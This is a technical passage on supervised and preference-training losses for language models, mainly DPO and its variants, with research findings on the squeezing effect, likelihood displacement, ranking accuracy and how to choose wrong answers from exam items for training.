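Whether DPO counts as reinforcement learning is mostly a question of terminology. DPO has a reinforcement-learning objective, but training minimizes a supervised loss computed from the model's probabilities for given texts. DPO works without reinforcement learning in the sense that the model does not generate answers to be scored during training.

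### Which of these losses are still in use

Cross-entropy has outlasted every other loss in this section. It is still a standard loss for post-training in 2026, both on its own and to prepare a model for preference training.

DPO is also still in use. Tang and Feng list Llama 3 among the models trained with it and use it as a main point of comparison. *LookAlike* applied it to answer options in 2025. Zhao's (2026) monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence*, devotes a section to deriving DPO.

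The older losses remain in use mainly as components of newer ones. Tang and Feng compare their method with nine existing ones, and neither unlikelihood nor PRO is among them. This suggests that the two are no longer standard baselines, though one table is weak evidence that researchers have abandoned them. SimPO uses T-Few's score per token, and RCPO uses T-Few's softmax over a whole set of options, with a reference model added. Listwise training is still less common than pairwise training, and Tang and Feng describe the field as relying predominantly on pairs.

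## What the mathematics of these losses guarantees

Of these losses, cross-entropy on the key gives the strongest guarantee about the model's answer. If the loss on an item is $L$, the key has probability $e^{-L}$, so a loss below 0.693 (the natural logarithm of 2) means the key's probability is above one half. No other answer can then be as likely, and a model that outputs the most probable token at every step will write the key. An average loss gives a weaker guarantee. If the average over the training items is 0.1, at most about 14% of them can have a loss above 0.693. These guarantees apply only to the training questions in their exact wording.

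A comparison loss constrains only the answers it compares. In the model from the previous section, Canberra (0.30) is six times as likely as Ottawa (0.05), so the logistic loss on that pair is only 0.154, yet the model's most common answer is Sydney (0.50). Training on all three pairs addresses this, since a loss below 0.693 on each pair means Canberra is more likely than every distractor. But Canberra may still be a rare answer, because pairwise losses, like the test that compares option texts, exclude answers that aren't on the list.

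### Lowering Ottawa alone

Pushing down a wrong answer can also move probability to the wrong place. Suppose that each answer is a single token and that training can move its score (its logit, $z_i$) freely. The derivative of Ottawa's log-probability is then

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_{\text{Ottawa}}}{\partial z_i} = \mathbf{1}[i=\text{Ottawa}] - \pi_i$$

where the first term is 1 for Ottawa's own score and 0 for the others. To make Ottawa less likely, training moves every score in the opposite direction. The table shows one step of size 1, first for lowering Ottawa alone and then for raising Canberra's log-probability relative to Ottawa's.

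| Answer | Probability before | Score change, Ottawa alone | Probability after | Score change, Canberra over Ottawa | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.500 | +0.50 | 0.579 | 0 | 0.337 |
| Canberra | 0.300 | +0.30 | 0.285 | +1 | 0.550 |
| Melbourne | 0.150 | +0.15 | 0.122 | 0 | 0.101 |
| Ottawa | 0.050 | −0.95 | 0.014 | −1 | 0.012 |

When training lowers Ottawa alone, Sydney, the tempting wrong answer, gains most. Canberra's score also rises, but Sydney's rises by more, so Canberra's probability falls. A smaller step would not avoid this. For a very small step, an answer gains probability only if its score rises by more than the probability-weighted average change. That average is +0.315, and Canberra's score rises by less.

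The problem comes from lowering the probability of an unlikely answer. If training lowered the probability of Sydney instead, Canberra would gain the most because it would be the most likely remaining answer. The unlikelihood loss in T-Few partly avoids the problem because it multiplies the downward push by $\pi/(1-\pi)$, which is 1 for Sydney and only 0.053 for Ottawa.

A pair with Canberra as the chosen response avoids the problem in this free case. The $\pi_i$ terms appear in both derivatives and cancel, so only the scores of Canberra and Ottawa change, and Canberra's probability always rises.

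### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this shift of probability towards the most likely answer the squeezing effect. They prove that in a softmax classifier, pushing down the probability of one answer always raises the probability of the most likely other answer. The remaining answers tend to lose probability if the distribution is peaked, and they lose more if the answer being pushed down was already unlikely.

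In a simulation with 50 classes, Ren and Sutherland pushed down a class with a probability of about 0.00001. The most likely class gained probability, while three other fairly likely classes lost a lot of it. When they pushed down the most likely class instead, its probability went to those three.

A pair protects the key only where both pushes apply after the same preceding text. Suppose the vocabulary splits "Canberra" into "Can" and "berra", and "Ottawa" into "Ott" and "awa". At the first position, "Can" rises and "Ott" falls, as in the table. At the second, training raises "berra" after "Can" and lowers "awa" after "Ott". Because these contexts differ, nothing offsets the downward push after "Ott", and the squeezing effect can occur there. A long distractor has many such positions.

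The model also uses the same weights in every context, so training on one context affects its predictions in others. For a small training step, Ren and Sutherland write the change in any prediction as a product of three factors: the model's current probabilities, a measure of how similarly the network treats the training input and the input being predicted, and the gradient of the loss with respect to the model's outputs. They illustrate the second factor with handwritten digits. Training on an image of a 4 makes the network more likely to label a 9 as a 4, because the two look alike. Lowering the probability of a distractor can likewise lower the probability of a similar key.

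Ren and Sutherland then ran DPO on 5,000 pairs from each of two public preference collections, using small Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. The margin between chosen and rejected responses kept growing, but both responses and their paraphrases became less likely. To see where the probability went, they tracked the model's top token at each position along the chosen response. The total log-probability of these tokens, which need not form a good or even coherent answer, rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the chosen responses themselves from −130 to −90.

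Longer SFT before DPO made the decline faster. This matters for the usual recipe of SFT on the keys followed by DPO on the pairs, because SFT makes the distractors less likely before DPO starts lowering their probability further. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) similarly attributes squeezing in vision-language models to "easy negatives", rejected answers that are already unlikely, and argues that DPO's weighting often fails to suppress their gradient enough.

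### Likelihood displacement

The squeezing effect is one cause of likelihood displacement, in which the chosen response becomes less likely even as the preference loss falls. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) show in *Unintentional Unalignment* that displacement can happen with a single prompt and one-token answers. Each prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. They fine-tuned the model on the chosen tokens, then ran DPO on one randomly selected prompt. The table gives the largest fall in the chosen token's probability during training, averaged over ten runs.

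| Model | Chosen over rejected | Probability of the chosen token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | no, yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |

The shift in the third row is harmless because the probability moved to another spelling of the same answer. In the other rows, the chosen and rejected tokens have similar meanings, and some of the probability moved to tokens with the opposite meaning.

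This can happen with one-token answers because a real model's token scores cannot change independently. A token's score is the inner product of its output vector with the hidden state, a list of numbers that the network computes from the prompt. Training the model to prefer Canberra over Melbourne moves the hidden state in the direction of Canberra's output vector minus Melbourne's.

Suppose that these vectors have two numbers each: (2, 1) for Canberra, (2, 0) for Melbourne, (1, 3) for Sydney and (0.74, 0) for Ottawa. The difference between Canberra and Melbourne is (0, 1). Moving the hidden state half a unit in that direction raises Canberra's score by 0.5 and Sydney's by 1.5. From the same starting probabilities, Canberra's probability falls from 0.30 to 0.17 and Sydney's rises from 0.50 to 0.76. The logistic loss on the Canberra–Melbourne pair still improves from 0.405 to 0.265, because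 Melbourne's probability falls by a larger proportion than Canberra's.

Training also adjusts the output vectors, which tends to raise Canberra's probability as in the free case, so the outcome depends on which effect is larger. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement is worse when the chosen and rejected tokens have similar output vectors, and when the output vectors of other likely tokens lie in the direction of their difference.

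For longer answers, the hidden states matter too. Razin and colleagues summarize their effect in the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\mathrm{CHES}_x(y^{+},y^{-}) = \langle H^{+}, H^{-}\rangle - \lVert H^{+}\rVert^2$$

Here $H^{+}$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the chosen response, and $H^{-}$ is the same sum for the rejected response. A higher score means the model represents the two responses as more similar. To test the score, Razin and colleagues trained models on sets of 512 pairs from different parts of the score's range. The chosen responses' log-probability always fell more with higher-scoring sets, and it rose with low-scoring sets. Edit distance, which counts the changes needed to turn one text into the other, did not predict displacement.

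In their most serious example, they trained two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled two answers per request from each model and marked refusals as preferable. For over 70% of the requests, both answers were refusals. After DPO, the refusal rate on the training requests fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The training aimed only at refusal, so a trade-off with helpfulness does not explain the drop.

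Ren and Sutherland's warning applies most to Ottawa, which the model rarely outputs, while Razin and colleagues' warning applies most to distractors that the model represents much like the key. A trainer who removes implausible options to reduce squeezing may therefore keep the ones that most resemble the key.

### Ranking accuracy

Even if the key's probability doesn't fall, DPO may leave it below the distractor's. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, measure this with ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which

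$$\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) \geq \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

This is the two-option version of comparing option texts. It differs from the accuracy of DPO's implicit reward, which measures only the change from the reference model.

Chen and colleagues found that most of the preference-tuned models they tested had ranking accuracies below 60% on common preference datasets, where chance is 50%. On AlpacaFarm, four widely used models scored 40% to 42% on total log-probability and 53% or 54% when it was divided by response length. The lower figures are partly due to chosen responses usually being longer, which reduces their total log-probability.

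DPO's optimum is much better than this. If a proportion $\alpha$ of raters prefers the chosen response, perfect training multiplies the reference model's ratio of chosen to rejected probability by $(\alpha/(1-\alpha))^{1/\beta}$. With 90% agreement and $\beta$ at 0.1, this factor is about 3.5 billion. If the answer key is always right, $\alpha$ is 1 and the optimal ratio is infinite. On AlpacaFarm, Chen and colleagues calculated median ideal accuracies of 93% to 99% for total log-probability. The poor rankings therefore arise mainly because training ends far from the optimum.

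Their theorem explains why the loss is a poor guide to how far training has got. Let $c$ be the logarithm of the rejected response's probability divided by the chosen one's, both under the reference model. The policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when

$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} \leq -\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

For Canberra against Sydney, $c$ is 0.511, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the loss only has to fall from 0.693 to 0.668 for the policy to favour Canberra. But with long answers, the reference model could easily favour the rejected answer by 30 in log-probability, and the loss would then have to fall to 0.049. Training that cut this gap from 30 to 10 would lower the loss to 0.127, which looks like success, but the policy would still favour the wrong answer.

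Chen and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained models on pairs of chatbot replies. In the run they describe in detail, which used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misordered pairs when validation loss was lowest. Most of the improvement came from widening margins that were already in the right direction. The hard pairs were also substantially longer than the easy ones, so short exam answers may be easier to reorder, though a stipulated fact could still be difficult. If the model is nearly certain of Canberra and gives Melbourne one chance in a million, training it to prefer Melbourne requires lowering the loss to 0.224.

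Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, call the underlying problem premature satisfaction. DPO gives a pair less weight as soon as the policy improves on the reference model, even if the policy still favours the rejected response. In their example, $\beta$ is 1, and the reference model favours the rejected response by 3 in log-probability and the policy by 1. DPO's weight is then 0.119, compared with 0.5 at the start of training. A better reference model only partly solves the problem, since the strongest of the three they tested still misordered about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback.

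Better ranking doesn't always mean better answers, either. Chen and colleagues also measured how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the model's own responses to a baseline's. Early in training, this win rate rose with ranking accuracy. Once the weights had moved far from the reference model, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell.

### Independence of irrelevant alternatives

The Bradley–Terry, Plackett–Luce and multinomial logit models all assume independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that adding an option does not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing any two existing options. Near-duplicate options violate this assumption. *RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of people choosing a favourite pet. If half choose "dog" and half choose "cat", adding "feline" should split the cat lovers and leave "dog" at one half. A logit model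 that gives all three options the same reward instead assigns each a probability of one third.

Learning from such choices can reverse a preference. Suppose 60% of people prefer either of two nearly identical answers to a third, and 40% prefer the third. If the 60% split evenly, the first two answers get 30% of the choices each and the third gets 40%, so a softmax fitted to these choices gives the third answer the highest reward. Xu and colleagues prove, under simplified assumptions, that both DPO and reward modelling can fail in this way with three or more options.

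They also trained a reward model on answers to one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize. Simulated raters preferred GPT-4's fuller answers about 70% of the time. The reward model predicted the raters' preference in around 70% of test cases when each set had one answer from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5. Its accuracy fell below 50% when each set had three answers from GPT-4 and one from GPT-3.5, because the three GPT-4 answers split the 70%. Each got about 23%, less than the 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer.

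An exam item with one unambiguous key avoids this reversal because the examiner always makes the same choice. Near-duplicate options still distort training. If the options include both "Sydney" and "Sydney, New South Wales", a softmax over implicit rewards initially directs half of its downward push at Sydney instead of a third. Adding a distractor such as "Canberra, ACT" would be worse, because the loss would then push down a correct answer.

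The same problem affects wordings that aren't in the options. Xu and colleagues consider a loss that makes a model's probabilities match people's choices between individual texts. If 60% of people prefer an idea with 10 equivalent wordings to an idea with 100, the model expresses the more popular idea only 13% of the time. Answer keys don't have this 60–40 split, but a loss that compares "Canberra" with "Sydney" still doesn't directly constrain the probability of "It's Sydney, of course".

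### Proposed repairs

Adding an SFT term for the chosen response restores a guarantee on the key's absolute probability. If the DPO loss plus $\lambda$ times the cross-entropy equals $\varepsilon$, that probability is at least $e^{-\varepsilon/\lambda}$, because neither term can be negative. For $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the bound is 0.61 when $\lambda = 1$ but below 0.01 when $\lambda = 0.1$. A small SFT term therefore guarantees little, though it may still help in practice.

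In the refusal experiment, adding an SFT term prevented the drop in refusals. Filtering out pairs with similar responses raised refusals further, but Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusals fell again when they kept more. A trainer with a limited set of exam items might not want to discard at least 85% of them.

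In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue against discarding difficult pairs, which they define as those with similar quality ratings. DPO worked worse on these pairs than on easy ones, but SFT on the chosen responses still helped. Their method, MixDPO, therefore applies DPO to the easy pairs and then SFT to the difficult ones, and it beat DPO on three benchmarks of open-ended answers. This is only indirect evidence against filtering by CHES, because similar ratings are not the same as high CHES scores. For exam items, it suggests dropping the preference loss on a troublesome pair but keeping the cross-entropy loss on the correct answer.

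Ren and Sutherland instead propose SFT on both the chosen and the rejected responses before DPO, so that the rejected ones are no longer unlikely when DPO lowers their probability. After four passes of DPO, the resulting model's answers won 69% of comparisons against the standard recipe's with ChatGPT as the judge, and 60% with Claude. But the rejected responses in their data were mostly reasonable answers. With exam questions, the same method would first train the model to give false answers, which seems a risky way to teach facts.

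Other repairs change the preference loss. Anchored losses, such as APO, explicitly constrain how far the chosen or rejected response's probability can drift. This addresses displacement more directly than identity preference optimization (IPO), which limits how much the margin between the two responses can grow. Razin and colleagues found displacement under IPO as well.

Yuan and colleagues change DPO so that it ignores the reference model on pairs which that model ranks in the wrong order. They report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on instruction-following benchmarks. Their loss still depends only on a difference, so it does not rule out displacement.

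Researchers still treat displacement as an open problem. *Suan* (2026) describes it as a structural consequence of the gradients in this family of losses, and *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) calls it a critical issue. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) changes the optimizer instead of the loss. It attributes squeezing to directions in which the loss curves steeply, and predicts from theory that penalizing this curvature weakens it.

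*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL penalty behind DPO with a different measure of distance from the reference model. It reports that the resulting loss, SquaredPO, resists displacement better than DPO and performs competitively on standard benchmarks. Its main test tracked the probability of the chosen responses in a collection of Reddit summaries and used GPT-4 to judge quality. This test is useful evidence about displacement, but it doesn't show whether SquaredPO makes a model's factual answers more accurate.

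## Experiments on the choice of wrong answers

Most of these repairs change the loss, but a trainer can also keep the loss and change the plausibility, number or origin of the wrong answers, or how close they are to the correct one. Few experiments vary only one of these properties, and some of the most relevant experiments train a reward model or use reinforcement learning instead of training the policy with a supervised loss.

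### Chosen and rejected answers in DPO

There is some evidence that the choice of wrong answers hardly matters. In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) kept the chosen responses fixed and varied the quality of the rejected ones, and DPO's performance changed little. When they fixed the rejected responses instead, better chosen responses consistently improved performance.

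They explain this with a formula for the policy that minimizes the DPO loss. If the chosen responses come from a distribution $\pi_w$ and the rejected ones independently from $\pi_l$, that policy is

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

An answer gains probability if it is more common among the chosen responses than among the rejected ones. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia, and Canberra is nearly always the chosen response. Whether a trainer rejects Sydney in 60% of pairs and Ottawa in 20%, or the reverse, the ratio of chosen to rejected appearances is close to zero for both cities.

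But the formula describes perfect training, and Chen and colleagues found that real DPO runs end far from their optimum. The wrong answers can therefore affect how close training gets to the optimum, even if they barely affect the optimum itself. The distractors are also the main thing a trainer can vary, because the key of an exam item is already correct and only its wording can be improved.

*Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) argues that DPO fails to raise the probability of chosen responses because rejected responses dominate the loss. The derivative of the DPO loss with respect to a response's probability is inversely proportional to that probability. If the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.55 and Ottawa 0.05, the loss is eleven times as sensitive to a small change in Ottawa's probability as to the same change in Canberra's. Cho and colleagues report that their variant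 of DPO, which limits the influence of the rejected response, outperforms existing methods. Their argument is compatible with Pan and colleagues' results, because a rejected answer can strongly affect training without teaching the model much.

### Plausibility

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the effect of wrong answers separately from that of right ones. They used ordinary SFT to train one copy of Mistral-7B on questions with correct answers and another on the same questions with wrong answers. To answer a test question, they scored each option by its log-probability under the first copy minus its log-probability under the second. This difference estimates $\log(\pi_w/\pi_l)$, the logarithm of the ratio in Pan and colleagues' formula.

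On ARC, a benchmark of grade-school science questions, the original model scored 60.0%. SFT on 6,615 correct answers raised this to 66.3%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81.2%. Most of the gain came early, with the increase from 64 to 128 wrong answers adding nearly 15 points. Doubling the number of correct answers added less than one point.

They then varied the source of the wrong answers. For the question "Which substance is a compound?", whose correct answer is table salt, a wrong answer could be "salt water" (another option for the same question), "reduce the energy requirements" (an answer to a different ARC question) or "is playing the piano" (from HellaSwag). More plausible wrong answers gave higher accuracy, but even with the HellaSwag answers, accuracy reached about 70%, higher than with SFT alone. The model can't have learned any science from these, so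 part of the benefit probably comes from the subtraction itself, which may cancel a general preference for certain phrasings.

Some of the remaining gain may not reflect knowledge either. Accuracy on HellaSwag rose from 83.2% to 96.3%, but that benchmark's wrong endings are machine-generated, so the second copy may have learned to recognize machine-generated text. Two copies combined in this way also can't easily generate answers, so these results apply only to ranking options.

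Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, tested how the plausibility of distractors affects reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In their setup, the model writes out its reasoning, picks an option and receives a reward if its choice matches the key. The researchers measured a distractor's strength as its share of the model's wrong choices over eight attempts. They cut ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro down to the key and one distractor, trained the model on these, and tested it on questions with all ten options.

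| Distractor kept for training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Replacing the weakest distractor with a random one gained 3.1 and 6.8 points, while replacing a random distractor with the strongest gained less than one point. So avoiding very weak distractors seems much more important than finding the strongest.

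This is only indirect evidence about supervised losses. In reinforcement learning, a weak distractor lets the model reach the correct answer by elimination and earn a reward despite bad reasoning. A supervised loss on answer texts gives no such reward, but there are other reasons to avoid weak distractors in supervised training. A distractor to which the model already assigns low probability contributes little to the softmax over log-probabilities, and with DPO it can cause the squeezing effect.

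### Replacing weak distractors

Guo and colleagues also developed a procedure for improving existing items, which they call Iterative Distractor Curation. For a question with three distractors, it works as follows:

1. The model that is about to be trained answers the question several times. Each distractor that it picks at least once goes into a pool.
2. If the pool has fewer than three distractors, a second model writes the missing ones. The first model answers the question again, and any new distractor that it picks joins the pool.
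3. Once the pool is full, the second model writes one candidate to replace the weakest distractor. The swap happens only if the candidate proves stronger.
4. A separate check discards candidates that mean the same as the key.
5. After seven rounds, the procedure selects the version with the most distractors that work. If several versions tie, it takes the one on which the first model scored lowest. Original distractors fill any empty places.

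Guo and colleagues applied this to about 10,000 medical exam questions and tested the trained models on five medical benchmarks. Qwen2-7B averaged 39.4% without training, 40.9% after training on the original distractors and 42.6% after training on the improved ones. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 48.6%, 49.5% and 51.9%. Their headline gains of 3.23 and 3.27 points are relative to the untrained models, and the gains over training on the original distractors are 1.73 and 2.45 points.

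A repeat with three random seeds doesn't show whether these smaller gains are reliable, because its "original" baseline averages 39.3% and 48.6%, almost exactly the accuracy of the untrained models. A three-run experiment on law questions gives clearer support. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 71.1%, although the test set had only about 100 questions.

The strength estimates also look noisy. In Guo and colleagues' worked example, a question about heart murmurs starts with three distractors that the model never chose. After two rounds of filling and two of replacement, it ends with the same three distractors, now marked as effective.

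### The number of distractors

Guo and colleagues trained models on the same questions with two, four, six, eight or ten options and tested every model on all five formats. Llama averaged 63.1% after training with two options and between 65.5% and 66.1% with more. Qwen2-7B showed no clear trend, with averages between 57.2% and 59.2%.

Matching the training format to the test format mattered more. On two-option questions, Llama scored 80.3% when trained with two options and 77.0% when trained with ten. On ten-option questions, it scored 52.4% and 58.6%, respectively. This is partly because two-option training gave both models a selection bias, which made them pick A and B too often when they had ten choices. Training that hides the options can't create this bias. A mixture of formats came within half a point of the best single format for both models, so a trainer who shows the options can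 vary their number.

These results fit Tang and Feng's finding that going from two candidates to five raised only one of three scores. More wrong answers seem to help a little, but they take noticeably more computation.

In best-of-N sampling, a trainer builds preference pairs from a model's own responses. The model writes $N$ responses to a prompt, and a judge picks the best as the chosen response. The rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, studied what a reward model learns from such pairs.

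In a simplified version where the rejected response is an independent random draw, they show that the difference in learned reward between two responses grows roughly as

$$N\log\frac{F(y)}{F(y')}$$

where $F(y)$ is the proportion of the model's responses that are no better than $y$. For responses at the 90th and 60th percentiles, this is 0.8 for $N=2$ and 6.5 for $N=16$. A bigger difference is easier to learn from few examples. But with a large $N$, nearly every chosen response is close to the top, so the data contain few comparisons between middling responses.

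On synthetic data, a large $N$ was better for small training sets, but with 131,072 pairs, $N=2$ was up to 10 points more accurate than $N=8$. On UltraFeedback prompts, 2,048 pairs with $N=16$ worked as well as 8,192 pairs with $N=2$. The smaller set needed a quarter as many judgments but twice as many generated responses. Rejecting the worst response worked better than rejecting a random one when there were few pairs, but the two methods worked about equally well when there were many.

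Exam items resemble the case of a very large $N$. The key is always the best answer, and no pair compares one distractor with another. This is fine if the only goal is to separate the key from everything else.

Pukdee and colleagues also changed which responses the model tended to produce. For grade-school maths, they tested whether the reward model could tell a correct solution from the highest-scoring incorrect one. Adding more top-scoring responses to the candidates made it worse at this, apparently because it had fewer plausible but flawed solutions to learn from. The result supports using near misses, but they tested only the reward model and leave open the effect on a policy.

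### Closeness to the key

Two answers can differ in ways unrelated to which is better, such as length, tone or layout, and a preference loss can use any of these differences to separate them. D’Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, try to remove these irrelevant differences with a method called CLAIR. The model being trained writes an answer, and a stronger model revises it, changing as little as possible. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. In one example, the revision corrects the number of Parisian restaurants in a list from two to three and keeps most of the text.

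They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs, using the same 32,000 prompts from UltraFeedback for all four. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4-turbo wrote the revisions. They tested the results on the June and August 2024 versions of MixEval-Hard, a collection of difficult questions with known answers. The table shows the change in points on each version, always for the best of 18 checkpoints, so all the figures are somewhat optimistic.

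| Chosen over rejected | DPO | APO-zero | SFT on chosen only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the model's answer (CLAIR) | +0.55, +5.05 | +7.65, +5.95 | +0.65, +2.70 |
| GPT-4-turbo's own answer over the model's | −5.00, −3.10 | −1.70, −4.85 | +2.45, +5.05 |
| Better over worse of the model's two answers | +4.00, +5.20 | +4.65, +5.35 | +0.65, +4.20 |
| Better over worse of other models' answers | +1.10, +4.30 | +0.80, +4.65 | −1.95, +2.85 |

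The top two rows give the most informative comparison for closeness. In both, the model produces the rejected response and GPT-4-turbo produces the chosen one. The chosen and rejected texts share 43% of their tokens in CLAIR and 24% in the other set. CLAIR did better with both preference losses, by 5.6 to 10.8 points. The other set did worse because it paired GPT-4-turbo's own answers with very different rejected ones. The quality of those chosen answers can't explain the gap, since SFT on them worked better than SFT on GPT-4-turbo's revisions. This experiment varies the chosen response, but a trainer can produce the same closeness by rewriting the distractor.

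CLAIR's best result depends on the loss. APO-zero minimizes $-\sigma(\hat r(x,y_w))+\sigma(\hat r(x,y_l))$, so it separately raises the chosen response's reward and lowers the rejected one's, whereas DPO controls only the difference between them. With DPO, CLAIR gained just 0.55 points on the June version, less than the gain from pairs of the model's own answers. This fits Razin and colleagues' finding that similar pairs cause more displacement, though pairs that share many tokens don't necessarily have a high CHES score.

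A trainer with exam items could insert each option into the same sentence template, so that "The capital of Australia is Canberra" is paired with "The capital of Australia is Sydney" and the two differ only in the fact. Given CLAIR's results, it would be sensible to train on such pairs with APO-zero or with an added SFT term on the correct answer.

### Written distractors and the model's own mistakes

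The bottom two rows of the table compare on-policy and off-policy pairs. With DPO, training on the model's own answers gained 2.9 points more on the June version and 0.9 more on the August version. But models weaker than Llama-3-8B-Instruct wrote about 80% of the chosen responses in the off-policy set, so the difference could come from the quality of the chosen responses rather than the origin of the rejected ones.

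Pan and colleagues analyse on-policy wrong answers theoretically, in a simplified case where the chosen responses stay fixed and the current model keeps generating new rejected ones. They show that DPO then essentially reduces to SFT on the chosen responses.

A short calculation gives a similar result for an exam item. For any language model, the gradients of the answers' log-probabilities, weighted by the answers' probabilities, sum to zero. If the model gives the key a probability $p$ and the trainer rejects only its wrong answers, as often as it produces them, the average DPO gradient at the start of training is proportional to

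$$\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)+\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y^{+}\mid x)$$

This is the gradient of SFT on the key, multiplied by 1.43 if the model initially gives Canberra a probability of 0.30. Training against the model's own mistakes therefore initially moves it in the same direction as SFT. Training against written distractors, which DPO initially weights equally, moves it in a different direction if they don't match its mistakes.

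*Differential Information Distribution* (2025) describes a split in the literature over whether rejected responses should differ from the chosen ones as much as possible or as little as possible. It instead derives an ideal distribution for them, assuming that the chosen responses come from the reference model:

$$\pi_l(y)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\left(\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)}{\pi^{*}(y)}\right)^{\beta}$$

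In the earlier example, where $\beta$ is 0.5 and the target policy $\pi^{*}$ gives Canberra a probability of 0.760, the ideal rejected response is Sydney 62% of the time, Melbourne 19%, Canberra 14% and Ottawa 6%. The wrong answers have the same proportions relative to one another as in the model's own output. Canberra appears among the rejected responses because the model's own samples also serve as chosen responses, and most of those samples are wrong.

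*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) also gives theoretical support for sampling during training, but for a different reason. In its analysis, more frequent high-quality responses strengthen the gradient. With exam items, the correct answer already provides a high-quality response every time.

Guo and colleagues' reinforcement-learning results suggest that a stronger model doesn't necessarily write more useful distractors. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 52.5% on the medical benchmarks with distractors it wrote itself, compared with 51.9% with those from each of four larger models. In one experiment, human distractors did better. Llama scored 58.6% with nine original distractors, compared with 56.1% with one original and eight it wrote itself. Qwen2-7B showed no such disadvantage.

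Wrong answers can also come from mistakes that people make. Lee, Kim and Jo (2025), in *Generating Plausible Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions via Student Choice Prediction*, trained a model to predict which of two distractors more students would pick. It was right 67.5% of the time on computer-science questions, compared with 50% for guessing. Such distractors are useful for testing students, but for training a language model, counting that model's own mistakes is easier and more directly relevant.

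### Shortcuts in the options

A test-taker who doesn't know the subject can identify the key from how the options are written. Examiners sometimes make the key longer than the distractors because they word it carefully to make it exactly right, or they write the distractors in a different style. Such clues can be strong enough that Chandak and colleagues' model scored 83% on TruthfulQA without seeing the questions.

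Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, studied a less noticeable clue, how often the options' subjects come up in large collections of text. For each item, they retrieved the five Wikipedia passages most similar to the options taken together, without the question, and assigned each passage to the closest option. Always picking the option with the most passages beat guessing by 0.9 to 9.0 percentage points on four sets of human-written items. The largest gain was on SciQ, a set of science questions, with a score of 34.0% against 25%. The advantage was not consistent in a broader collection of texts, so this is a fairly weak clue.

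According to Zotos and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues found in *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) that language models generally beat chance when given only the answer options. Possible explanations include memorized questions and inferring the missing question from the options. For example, if only one of four cities is a national capital, the question is probably about capitals. Such inference takes real knowledge, so a high score without the question doesn't prove that the items are badly written.

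What a model would learn from flawed items depends on whether the training prompt includes the options. If it does, the model can learn a rule such as "pick the longest", which is useless when a user asks a question without options. If it doesn't, the loss can still favour whatever features the keys share. Training on long, carefully qualified keys might teach the model to give long, carefully qualified answers that are no more accurate. The frequency clue could even teach the wrong fact. Sydney probably appears in more texts than Canberra, so a model that had learned to favour the more familiar name would become more likely to name Sydney as Australia's capital.

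Using a model to write new distractors doesn't reliably remove the frequency clue. On SciQ, Qwen3-80b's distractors strengthened it, and the rule scored 39.0%. With GPT-OSS-120B's distractors, the rule scored only 19.4%, so the clue pointed away from the correct answer.

A more dependable remedy is to reuse the same options with different questions. If Canberra is the correct answer to "What is the capital of Australia?" and Sydney is the correct answer to "What is the largest city in Australia?", a model cannot identify both answers from the options alone. A trainer can also fit a small model to the options without the questions, then inspect or drop the held-out items it answers correctly.

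### The risks of hard distractors

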